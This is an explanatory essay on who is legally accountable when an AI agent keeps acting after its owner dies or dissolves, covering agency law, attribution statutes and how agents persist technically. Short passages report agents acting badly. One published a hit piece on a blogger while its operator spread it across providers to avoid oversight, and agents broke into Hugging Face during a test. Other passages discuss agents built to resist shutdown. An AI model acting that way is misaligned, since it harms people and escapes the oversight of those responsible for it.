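# Accountability for AI agents whose principal has died or dissolved

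## AI agents, principals and the law that connects them

An AI agent is software that uses AI to choose and carry out actions, such as purchases or trades, without a person approving each one. It normally acts on behalf of a person or organisation, which lawyers call the principal. When the principal dies or dissolves, the software may keep running as a principal-less agent, which raises the legal question of who is accountable for what it does. The relevant rules, most of which are much older than AI agents, come from agency, contract, inheritance, trusts and company law.

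Suppose the owner of a small café sets up an AI agent to order coffee beans. She gives it a login at a wholesaler that sells on thirty days' credit, tells it roughly how much stock she likes to hold, and then dies. Four days later, stock runs low and the agent orders $2,000 worth of beans. The wholesaler, which has filled such orders for two years and does not know she has died, ships them. The cost could fall on her heirs, the wholesaler, or conceivably the firm that supplied the software. The agent cannot bear it, because under current law software owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Few if any courts have decided such a case, so the answer has to start from the rules for people who act on behalf of others.

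### Principal, legal agent and third party

If the owner had employed a human buyer, the buyer would be her legal agent, meaning a person or company with authority to change someone else's legal position. The wholesaler would be the third party. An order within the buyer's authority would create a contract between the owner and the wholesaler, and the buyer would ordinarily not be a party to it.

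In the United States, the usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that the American Law Institute wrote and courts often consult. Under its definition, which the law professor Noam Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent must put the principal's interests first.

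An agent's authority can arise in different ways. Actual authority rests on what the principal told the agent, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority rests on what the principal led the third party to believe, so it can bind a principal who privately told the agent to stop. Ratification happens after the fact, when a principal learns the facts of an unauthorised deal, accepts it and so becomes bound by it. In a June 2026 post, the US law firm FKKS applied these ideas to software. A user's settings and permission toggles could be evidence of express authority, and regularly letting the software handle a class of tasks without intervening could be evidence of implied authority. A business that puts an AI agent on its website should expect customers to argue that the agent's statements are the company's own.

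A human agent who exceeds their authority can also be liable for the loss. In an example from Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, a principal allows an agent up to $100 to send a document overnight, and the agent spends $150. If the extra spending was outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50. An AI agent can overspend in the same way, but it has no money of its own to repay the difference. According to *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an article by the law firm Venable, the law can divide the loss between principal and agent when a human agent goes rogue, but with an AI agent there is no second legal actor to take a share.

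### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings and companies qualify, but software does not, so it cannot take the buyer's place in the triangle, however well it does the buyer's work. It cannot give the consent that the Restatement definition requires or owe anyone a duty.

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches the same conclusion for British, Australian and US law in an article whose abstract is reproduced in *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (Solum, 2026). McCullagh considers "AI agent" a functional and technological label that is legally inaccurate. Without legal personality, the systems cannot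 assent, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property (or, therefore, act as trustees) or bear responsibility.

The prevailing view treats AI agents as tools, but its support in the Restatement is thinner than the confident wording suggests. Kolt points out that the comment on programs carries the qualifier "at present", and that its drafters cited only one article for it and passed over earlier scholarship on the other side. John Fischer had argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it as one. Matthew Scherer later added that agency law already expects agents to be intelligent, to exercise discretion and sometimes to do the opposite of what the principal told them. An AI purchasing agent does at least some of these things, unlike a simple tool such as a hammer.

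Most writers who now apply agency law to AI agents do so by analogy. Kolt calls it an analytic lens and leaves open whether its doctrines apply directly. The analogy highlights familiar problems: an agent may have information the principal lacks, interpret a broad instruction too broadly, or delegate work to other agents. The usual remedies work less well for AI agents, because a principal cannot cut their pay and will find it hard to monitor them when they act at great speed and scale.

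Riedl and Desai find a close match between implied authority and what computer scientists call under-specification, the impossibility of writing down every constraint on a task. They mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Whether that was an error depends on what the user would have wanted, which could change during a bird-flu shortage. They also identify two duties that designers of AI agents have largely neglected, loyalty and disclosure. An agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450, because the firm that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller, would breach the duty of loyalty if it were human. Disclosure matters in agency law because knowing whether a principal exists, and who it is, lets a third party decide whether to deal, and the café's wholesaler would have wanted to know both.

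There are serious objections to treating agency law as more than an analogy for AI. Among the critics Kolt cites, Anthony Bellia thinks a relationship with a bot would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent, and Shawn Bayern thinks agency law complicates cases where algorithms behave unexpectedly and adds new ambiguities. Simon Chesterman's point matters most for deciding who bears losses. A principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority. If courts applied that rule to AI, the user could escape liability in exactly the cases where the system did something nobody had foreseen. Liability would then fall on a program, whereas treating the system as a tool leaves the risk with the user.

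Kolt suggests a possible reconciliation, in which the case for agency doctrine grows stronger as the system becomes more autonomous. The law may eventually take this approach. For now, the analogy seems most useful for working out what a user allowed, and much less useful for deciding who pays. Whether the law treats the system as an agent or a tool also affects what happens when the principal dies, because a legal agent's authority ordinarily ends with the principal, while a tool has no authority in the first place.

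Courts sometimes treat the company behind the software, rather than the software itself, as a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, as FKKS recount, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, was an agent of the employers who used it.

### Whose act is an automated order?

If the software is a tool, the law needs rules of attribution, which determine whose act an automated act counts as. Legislators began writing such rules for ordering systems and websites in the 1990s, and they work fairly well while the principal exists.

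In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model statute adopted by the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved by any means, including evidence that a security procedure, such as a password check, worked. Under the drafters' comment, a person's acts include the operations of their "electronic agent". One of the comment's examples is a purchase order that a computer issues in a person's name because that person programmed it to order goods when inventory data meet set conditions.

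Under *Section 14*, as enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. They were writing about systems that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

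Congress addressed similar questions in 2000 in the E-SIGN Act, the federal statute on electronic signatures. Under section 101(h), a court may not deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The AI company TinyFish has noted the importance of this condition, since the statute doesn't explain what makes a machine's action attributable to anyone. E-SIGN leaves other law to determine who is responsible.

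The most detailed rule is international. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published its Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators, after adopting the text in July 2024. The sequence in article 7 is as follows:

1. If the parties have agreed a procedure for attribution, for example by accepting the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs between them.
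2. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. An unexpected outcome is not, on its own, a reason to deny attribution.

A court would identify the user by looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. The guide's factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, the purpose of the contract and trade practice. The user need not have known about the particular order. UNCITRAL also leaves agency law in place, since the person using the system may be doing so for someone else. It separates attribution from liability, and establishing whose act it was is ordinarily the first step towards deciding who owes what.

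Article 8, which is optional, makes an exception for some unexpected actions by an agent. If the café's agent ordered two tonnes of beans, the wholesaler could rely on the order unless the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. UETA has no equivalent rule for errors by the machine itself and generally leaves them to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

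A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL's September overview of its texts (2026) lists model laws only up to 2022, so it does not show whether any state has enacted this one.

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada's policy excluded applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its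 own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision was about negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong, so it does not establish that a chatbot can bind its owner to a contract. It does show that a tribunal may readily reject a company's attempt to blame its own software. The case was easy in one respect, because Air Canada still existed and could pay damages.

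### Three ways to lose a principal

When the owner dies, her property and debts become her estate, and a personal representative takes charge of it. The representative is either an executor she named in her will or an administrator a court appoints, and collects the property, pays the debts and distributes the rest. If she had placed the café in a trust during her life, a trustee would be in charge of it instead. A trustee holds legal title to the trust property and must manage it for the beneficiaries or for a stated purpose. In either case, a living person or a company can eventually step in, but this may not happen by Thursday.

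Organisations end through dissolution, their formal end in law, and winding up, the process of settling their affairs, but the order varies. An English company usually winds up before it dissolves, while a corporation in many US states dissolves first and continues for a time so that it can wind up. Property that an English company still owns when it dissolves generally passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. Some online groups never formally end. For example, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members make decisions and hold funds through programs on a blockchain, can simply lose its members.

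The last way is loss of control or abandonment. The principal still exists but has lost the credentials, lost the agent to an intruder, or stopped paying attention. The agent's acts could still be attributed to the principal, and the dispute is likely to be over evidence. Under UETA, for example, records of a security procedure may defeat a claim that a hacker placed the order. In the abstract that Solum posted, McCullagh argues that when a system is hijacked, its developer and deployer are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct added to the risk, above all through poor security. He concludes that victims of hacked systems face a gap in the available remedies.

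The café order shows why the attribution rules are hard to apply after a death. Under UETA, the wholesaler could argue that the owner's act was setting up the agent, which she did while alive. Her executor could reply that she was no longer alive to use the agent on Thursday. UNCITRAL's factors, which ordinarily point to one person, now point to several: the owner deployed the agent, whoever holds her passwords may control it, and her heirs may receive the beans. E-SIGN doesn't settle the question, because its proviso assumes that there is a "person to be bound". All three texts depend on an existing person to whom a court can attribute the act, and none has a provision for when that person has died or been dissolved.

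## How an AI agent keeps running after its principal is gone

The owner's death does not affect the software. To place an order on Thursday, the café's agent still needs five things that somebody has to supply: a computer to run on, access to an AI model, credentials for the services it uses, money, and a task loop, the program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. Some of these run out within weeks of a death, but others can last for years because they depend on a billing cycle or a password's expiry date rather than on whether the owner is alive.

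### What an agent needs

Most agents do not contain their own AI model. At each step the task loop sends a request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the agent's owner pays for it, as Hu, Liu and Rong explain in *Trustless Autonomy* (2025). The provider can halt the agent at once by banning the account or retiring the interface the agent uses. Paid model access is also hard to replace. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *ClawCoin* (2026) that it belongs to one account at one vendor and can't be transferred. An owner can do without a provider by downloading an open model and running it herself, but someone must then keep its machine powered and connected.

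Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that give the agent access to other people's systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the person who asks for a task, the software that chooses an action, the system that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The café's wholesaler therefore receives a valid login and an order in the usual form, neither of which shows whether the owner is alive.

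Nobody seems to have measured how long each supply lasts after the principal dies, so the periods below are estimates based on how such services usually bill and expire.

| What the agent needs | Who usually supplies it | What ends it | How long it may last without the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | The owner's own machine, a cloud company, or a network of independent hosts | An unpaid bill, or someone switching off the machine | Weeks on a monthly bill; indefinitely on a machine at home that nobody unplugs |
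| Model access | A model provider, through the owner's account | A failed payment, a ban, or the retirement of the model | Weeks on a monthly plan, up to a year on an annual one; no fixed end for a downloaded model |
| Credentials | Each service that the agent uses | Expiry, cancellation, or closure of the account | Minutes for a short-lived token; years for a password or key with no expiry date |
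| Money | A bank or card company, an employer, or a cryptocurrency wallet | A blocked card, a frozen account, or an empty balance | Until the bank learns of the death, or until the balance runs out |
| Task loop | The owner, or the firm that sells the agent | A stop condition, a crash, or the loss of computing | Indefinitely, unless someone wrote in an end date |

An agent stops altogether if it loses its computer, its model or its task loop, but after losing a single credential it can continue any work that doesn't require that credential.

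### A consumer agent on a payment card

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into levels by how much they depend on people. At the first level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and anyone who can shut down the process or cancel the credentials can end the agent. The café's agent is at this level, as are most consumer agents.

Suppose the café's owner paid for her agent with a monthly subscription on her debit card. Once her bank learns of her death, it will normally block the card. The next charge then fails. The provider sends a few reminders that nobody reads, then suspends the service, and the agent stops without anyone having decided to stop it.

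But the failed payment can come late. If the subscription renewed the day before she died, the agent has about a month left, and Thursday's order goes through. The blocked card does not stop the order either, because the wholesaler sells on credit and never charges the card. If no one tells the bank, the card may keep working until it expires, often several years later, as long as there is money in the account. An annual plan paid in advance also delays the failed payment. Non-payment fairly dependably ends a consumer agent, but it does little to protect anyone from what the agent does before then.

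### A company agent with no current owner

When an employee sets up an agent at work, the company usually pays the cloud and model bills. The agent often logs in through a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. If the employee dies or resigns, the payments continue.

The company is still the agent's principal, but the person who knew what the agent was for and how to stop it is gone. The agent's credentials still work and the company still pays for it, although nobody remembers it. If the company later dissolves, the agent can keep running until the bills eventually go unpaid and the hosts cut off its computing.

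*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes "revocation", which ends an agent's active session, from "de-provisioning", which permanently removes its identity and all its access rights. Companies should de-provision an agent as they would a departing employee. If they only end its session, the agent's registration and its standing with other systems may survive, and the leftover access rights become "orphaned privileges".

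Several recent surveys suggest that many companies would struggle to do this properly. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, questioned more than 500 security professionals for its 2026 survey. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 74% of organisations were already using AI agents or automations that need credentials. SC Media's *Survey*, an article on the same results, reports that 5% of security leaders did not know whether they had such agents, and that 92% of firms did not replace their machine credentials every 90 days. If nobody replaces a credential, it can easily keep working after the employee who requested it is gone.

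Aembit, which sells access controls for software, worked on a survey with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. (Organisations could use more than one method.) If an employee dies, closing their login may stop an agent that used it, but a shared account stays open because other programs and people still need it.

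The same organisations disagreed about who should be in charge of agent access. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reported that security teams led on it in 28% of them, developers or engineers in 21% and IT in 19%, while some organisations had no identifiable owner. Companies have ways to stop an agent they know about. Woollacott's account of the survey, *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, reported that 49% disabled identities or cancelled tokens and 42% shut down the computing environment.

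Other vendors report similar problems. Okta, which also sells identity software, covered more than 300 security chiefs and executives in its *Global CISO Insights 2026*. Fewer than half of the security chiefs could confidently say where their agents were. Orchid Security, another vendor, found that 40% of accounts were orphaned, meaning they were still usable after their users had gone, but that figure covers accounts of every kind. According to a 2025 World Economic Forum figure cited by O'Reilly, 51% of organisations had no clear ownership of AI identities.

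These companies sell remedies for the problem they measure, and they asked different questions, so averaging their figures would mean little. They also asked about missing owners inside companies that still exist, not about death or dissolution. Even so, the SANS results are broadly consistent with the vendors' own. In large firms, it is probably common for an agent to outlast the employee responsible for it.

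### An agent with its own wallet

Anyone who holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a long secret number, can spend what is in it. Unlike a bank account, the wallet has no card to expire and no bank to inform of a death, although the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds. If the agent's software holds the key, it can make payments without any action by its owner.

Such an agent can also rent computing without a bank account. On decentralised networks, independent owners rent out their machines for cryptocurrency. Some of these machines have a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent that keeps its private key there may have sole access to its money.

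How long the agent keeps running then depends on its income and costs. Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs, which they divide into model calls, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. If an agent holds a balance *B*, spends *C* an hour and earns a smaller amount *R* an hour, its money lasts *B* / (*C* − *R*) hours. Qu and colleagues cite one AI company's figure of about a dollar an hour for running an agent. At that price, a wallet with $10,000 and no income would last almost fourteen months after the owner's death, and anyone could extend that by sending it more money.

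However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, criticises the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet automates payments, but the operators of the model or the servers can still shut the agent down. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most current agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services.

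Qu and colleagues expect fully self-sustaining agents soon but accepted in April 2026 that none yet existed. The number of agents registered on blockchains is a poor guide to how many are running. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined one widely used registration system on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the registrations on the three blockchains had a valid file and at least one live service address, and most were placeholders.

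### What happened at Spore.fun

The closest thing to a field test is Spore.fun, an experiment launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a decentralised computing provider. Each agent issues its own meme coin, a token traded mainly for amusement or speculation, and uses the proceeds to rent computing from Phala, which says profitability determines whether an agent survives. If the token reaches a market value of $500,000, the agent may launch descendants. If it misses the target within a set period, for example 14 days, the agent shuts down and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

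For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent on the social network X, 16,268 of them replies. They also traced tokens and payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two core developers for an hour each.

The basic financial mechanism worked. Agents raised money, rented computing and launched descendants without a person approving each step. The original agent had 13 descendants over four more generations, but on 18 May 2025 only the original was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, and it had $114,072 in its wallet. Automated traders had bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers, and the developers had to rewrite the launch rules to keep later generations going.

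The agents also depended on people in other ways. X caps the number of posts per account and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, so it could silence an agent at any time. The developers also kept a kill switch that could end any agent. In an interview for *Trustless Autonomy*, a developer described how the switch could work automatically, with the server ceasing to run an agent when its market value fell for two weeks.

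The study has limits as evidence about agents without principals. It covers one project during a speculative boom, and Phala's staff supplied some of the data. The agents' income depended on traders' enthusiasm, which is less steady than demand from customers who need a service. Above all, the developers were alive and kept repairing the system. If everyone at Phala had disappeared that May, the original agent's savings might have covered its rent for some time, but the researchers could not observe how long the agent would have lasted.

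### Many suppliers and no one in charge

The same two researchers later turned to the question of responsibility. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that an agent on decentralised infrastructure rests on six layers, each with its own suppliers and its own reasons for disclaiming what the agent does:

1. The owners of cables and data centres carry traffic without examining it.
2. Internet service providers route packets of data whose encrypted contents they cannot read.
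3. The operators who process blockchain transactions must accept every valid one, whatever its purpose.
4. The people who rent out their machines cannot see what runs on them.
5. The makers of the sealed processors designed them so that even the maker has no remote access.
6. The agent itself makes the decisions, but it is not a legal person.

Hu and Rong call the result diffused accountability. Each supplier can reasonably say that another layer is responsible, and a regulator may find that no single firm can comply with an order. They present this as a matter of degree. If an identical agent ran on an ordinary cloud service, the cloud company could easily shut it down.

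Hu and Rong explain well why a victim might struggle to find a defendant, but they are too quick to conclude that people who cannot see what an agent does cannot stop it. A host who cannot read a program can still stop running it. The paper's main example of an agent beyond anyone's control is Spore.fun, whose agents, Hu and Rong write, cannot be terminated even by the original developers. Their own earlier field study contradicts this, and it is the better evidence because it drew on interviews with the people who built the system.

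Developers who keep some control over an agent may expect to remain responsible for it. One told Hu and colleagues that their team had not launched a particular token but controlled whether the agent kept running, "so legally we remain responsible". This is a developer's opinion, not a ruling, but it suggests that the difficult cases are those in which the last person with control has died or abandoned the agent, leaving only suppliers who never knew what they were supporting.

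### How many cases are there?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent that kept buying, selling or signing after its principal died, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. If a consumer agent ran for three weeks until a card failed, the family would probably mistake the result for an ordinary unpaid bill, and few executors would have a reason to publicise it.

In the closest documented cases, the principal is still alive. CINA Radio's *I Love You* (2026), a news item reprinted from NDTV, describes an AI researcher who fell ill and went to bed without telling two agents running locally. Over the next six hours, the agents searched files, sent more than 60 direct messages and tried to call the emergency services. The researcher's silence seems to have set off most of this activity.

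The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes MJ Rathbun, an agent that an anonymous operator set up to contribute to scientific software. After the agent published an attack on the blogger, the operator left it running for six days. The operator had also switched it between models from several providers, so that no one company had the full picture of what it was doing. The operator was alive and eventually came forward, but an agent in this position could lose its principal without any of its providers realising.

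The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in 2026 are a weaker parallel. The newsletter Hyperdimensional called them rogue but not sovereign, because they did not try to obtain their own computing power.

The accounts that do feature a dead principal are hypothetical. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a technical standard from 2035 that would require every blockchain agent to have a human heir, and they quote a fictional grieving family. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) is a speculative design for an agent that starts work only after its principal's death. Qu and colleagues take their example of a dead programmer whose software recruits killers from the 2006 novel *Daemon*. Meta has patented an AI model that could keep a dead user's account active, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had no plans to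 pursue it.

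## Contracts made after the principal's death

To compare the rules, suppose the café's agent places three orders instead of one. It orders $800 worth of beans the day before the owner dies, $1,200 worth on the third day after her death and $1,500 worth on the twelfth. The wholesaler accepts and ships each order on the day it arrives. Nobody tells the agent about the death. The owner's daughter tells the wholesaler on the ninth day, but its warehouse fills the last order anyway.

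The owner's estate owes the money for the $800 order because both sides made that contract while she was alive. For the other two orders, the law has long-established rules about human agents who keep buying in a dead person's name. Extending those rules to software is an inference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) reported that courts had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems.

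### The old rule: death ends authority at once

Under the older common-law rule, a principal's death ends the agent's authority immediately, even if nobody involved knows. In the English case *Blades v Free* (1829), a man had lived for some years with a woman who passed as his wife. He went abroad and died there, and a tradesman kept supplying her with goods until the news arrived. She could buy necessaries on his credit while he lived, but the court held that his executor did not have to pay for goods supplied after his death.

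Many American courts took the same view. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Rigs v. Cage* (1841), an agent had bought goods in Philadelphia for a man who, unknown to the agent, was already dead. The court stated the general rule that death is "an instantaneous and absolute revocation" of authority. In *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), the New York Court of Appeals explained, "There can be no agent where there is no principal."

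The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller explanation in *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). Lewis Rousmanier borrowed money from Hunt and, as security, gave him powers of attorney to sell Rousmanier's own interests in two ships. Rousmanier died insolvent in 1820 with most of the debt unpaid, and his administrators forbade the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that someone who acts under a power of attorney acts in the principal's name, and can do only what the principal could do. A transfer of property in a dead man's name would be "a manifest absurdity". The powers had therefore ended when Rousmanier died, although he could not have revoked them himself.

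Marshall recognised one exception, for a power "coupled with an interest". The holder must have an interest in the property itself, so that he can sell it in his own name. Hunt had only a claim on the proceeds. A mortgage would have been safer, but Hunt's lawyer had advised him to take the power of attorney.

The modern American exception is wider. Under section 3.13 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a power given as security survives its creator's death if the duty it secures also survives. A debt normally does, so Hunt would probably win today. But neither version covers the café's agent, which cannot own an interest in anything and buys only for the owner's benefit. The exception is more useful to a living lender whose program automatically sells a borrower's pledged shares, because the lender holds the interest.

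### The modern American rule: death takes effect on notice

The old rule was harsh on people who had dealt honestly with an agent, and some courts abandoned it. The treatise section *Termination Of Agent's Authority* records several decisions that required notice of the death to end the agent's authority, unless the agent had to act in the principal's own name. In *Ish v. Crane* (1862), a majority of the Ohio Supreme Court upheld a land sale that an agent made after the owner had died but before the death was known. Judge Gholson dissented, protesting that the majority had sacrificed an established principle "to save from its operation a hard case".

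Some of these decisions did not really change the rule. William Herbert Page pointed out in *The Law Of Contracts* that in some of them the administrator or heirs had accepted the benefit of the deal after learning the facts, which prevented them from denying the agent's authority. Similarly, the café owner's executor would find it hard to disown the order after using the beans.

The Restatement (Second) of Agency kept the old rule. Its section 120, quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, provided that death ends authority "without notice" to the agent, with some exceptions. The Restatement (Third) reversed this in 2006. The new rule, which appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) as section 3.07(2), has three parts:

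1. The death of an individual principal terminates the agent's actual authority.
2. The termination takes effect only when the agent has notice of the death.
3. It also takes effect against a third party when that third party has notice.

Under Section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

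If the café's buyer were human and had not heard about the death, the $1,200 order would bind the estate. If the buyer had heard but ordered anyway, the order would probably still bind the estate through apparent authority, because the wholesaler had no reason to think the buyer's authority had ended. The estate could then claim against the buyer for acting without authority. By day 12 the wholesaler knew about the death, so the $1,500 order would not bind the estate in either case.

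A Restatement is not legislation, but many states have statutes with a similar effect for powers of attorney, the documents in which one person authorises another to act for them. Under section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, as enacted in the Utah Code, termination does not affect an agent or other person who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it. Their acts bind the principal's "successors in interest". The Michigan Compiled Laws contain nearly the same words, and section 4304 of the California Probate Code expressly applies the rule to death.

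This protection would not cover the café's agent directly. The uniform act defines an agent as a person, and the owner did not appoint one by creating a login and choosing some settings. The protection would matter if she had given her brother a power of attorney and he had used the software to do the ordering, because a court could then ask whether he knew she had died.

England has kept more of the old rule. The Powers of Attorney Act 1971 protects people who rely on a power of attorney without knowing that the person who gave it has died, but a power of attorney must be made by deed. For informal arrangements like the café's, *Blades v Free* is still the starting point.

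### What would count as notice to an AI agent?

Under the Restatement, a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty. All of these tests are difficult to apply to software. Actual authority raises a similar problem because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a Restatement comment that an agent who lacks this belief has no actual authority.

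Taken literally, these rules give absurd results. If software believes nothing, it never had actual authority. If it had authority but cannot receive notice of the principal's death, that authority never ends, except against third parties who learn of the death. To use the agency analogy, a court would need a substitute for the agent's state of mind. It might look to a message in the agent's inbox, or to what its provider or the family knew.

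Suppose the daughter emails the address the agent orders from, explains that her mother has died and asks for the orders to stop. If the buyer were human, delivering the message to the right office could count as notice, even if nobody opened it. The same rule would have advantages for an AI agent, because the time of delivery is easy to prove and the family would have a simple way to give notice.

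Delivering notice of the principal's death may not change what the software does. The task loop may never open the message. If it does, the model may disregard the request, because developers try to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in strangers' messages, an attack known as prompt injection. Strong protection against impostors may therefore also make it hard to notify an agent of a real death. Even if the model's reply acknowledges the death, the next session may start with no record of the exchange.

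The opposite danger is that an agent receives a false message. Hu and Fangting describe a fictional 2035 standard in which a registry informs every compliant agent when its owner dies, and they imagine how people might attack it. Thieves could buy false death reports and take over a living person's agents, or suppress true reports so that a dead person's agents kept earning for whoever held the keys. An agent that passed automatically to someone else on its owner's death could give that person a reason to kill the owner. The imagined defences include several independent witnesses to each death and a waiting period in which the supposedly dead person can prove they are alive.

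This thought experiment doesn't show how often such fraud would occur, but it suggests that the proof required should depend on what the message does. Weak evidence could be enough for a message that only pauses the agent, because a living owner can restart the agent, but a message that transfers the agent's money needs much stronger proof.

Second, the company that runs the agent might learn of the death, perhaps because the daughter sends a death certificate to customer support and an employee files it. In agency law, an agent's knowledge can count as the principal's, and employees' knowledge can count as their company's. But no established rule treats a software supplier's knowledge as that of its customer's tool.

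The argument is stronger if the provider is itself the legal agent, the theory the court allowed to proceed against Workday. The provider would then have notice once its responsible staff did, and could be liable for any orders it continued to place. It is much less certain that a court would accept this theory for an ordinary software subscription.

Even without such a rule, it is useful to tell the provider that the principal has died. Desai (2026) argues that client-server software, in which a user's program depends on a central computer, can address several concerns about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. A provider that controls the server can suspend an account without the agent's cooperation. Suspension can stop further orders, but it does little to establish whether an earlier order was authorised.

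The family usually learns of the death first. But the daughter is neither the agent nor the wholesaler, so under section 3.07 her knowledge has no effect on the agent's authority. Counting her knowledge would encourage relatives to act promptly, though many will not know that the agent exists. It would also bring back most of the old rule, because families often know within hours and suppliers cannot find out what they know.

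A relative's silence can still matter under the Restatement's estoppel rule, section 2.05. A person who knows that others believe a transaction is on that person's account, and who doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them, can be liable for the resulting loss. The rule could apply to an executor who watches the agent place orders in the estate's name. It would probably not apply to a daughter with no role in the estate, because the wholesaler never thought it was selling to her.

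None of the three is a good substitute for a human agent's knowledge, although the inbox comes closest if the owner had designated an address for such messages and the agent was built to pause when one arrived. For software, the most workable approach is to consider what the third party knew instead of what the agent knew. The Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) already allows this, because under it the principal's death ends an agency "as to every person having notice". A court could apply those words to the wholesaler without deciding what the software knew.

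The wholesaler may also use an AI agent to read its email, but this is less of a problem because a company is still responsible for the software. If the daughter writes to the address the company gives its customers, the company can fairly bear the risk that its system mishandles the message.

It is harder to say when a supplier that has not been told of the death should begin to suspect it. Another order after two years of regular ones would not seem odd, but an unpaid invoice and several unanswered calls might. New payment systems could make suspicion less likely. Fortune (2026) describes a system in which the retailer checks each purchase by an AI agent against a signed record of what the user allowed. This record is good evidence of what the user wanted when she approved it, but does not show that she is still alive. Unless the record expires, it could make the supplier's belief that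 she is alive look reasonable for longer, and so increase the amount her estate has to pay.

### If the agent is only a tool

The owner's executor may prefer to avoid the notice question. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape a deal typically argue either that there was never an agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. The first argument is easy to make about software. If the café's agent is a tool, the question becomes whether the owner and the wholesaler made a contract.

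A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Under section 48 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which *Offer Termination by Operation of Law* (2020) reproduces, the power to accept an offer ends when either the person who made it or the person who received it dies, even if the other party doesn't know about the death. If the café's order is an offer to buy, the wholesaler cannot accept it after the owner's death. If the offer is instead the wholesaler's website listing, the owner's power to accept it ended at death.

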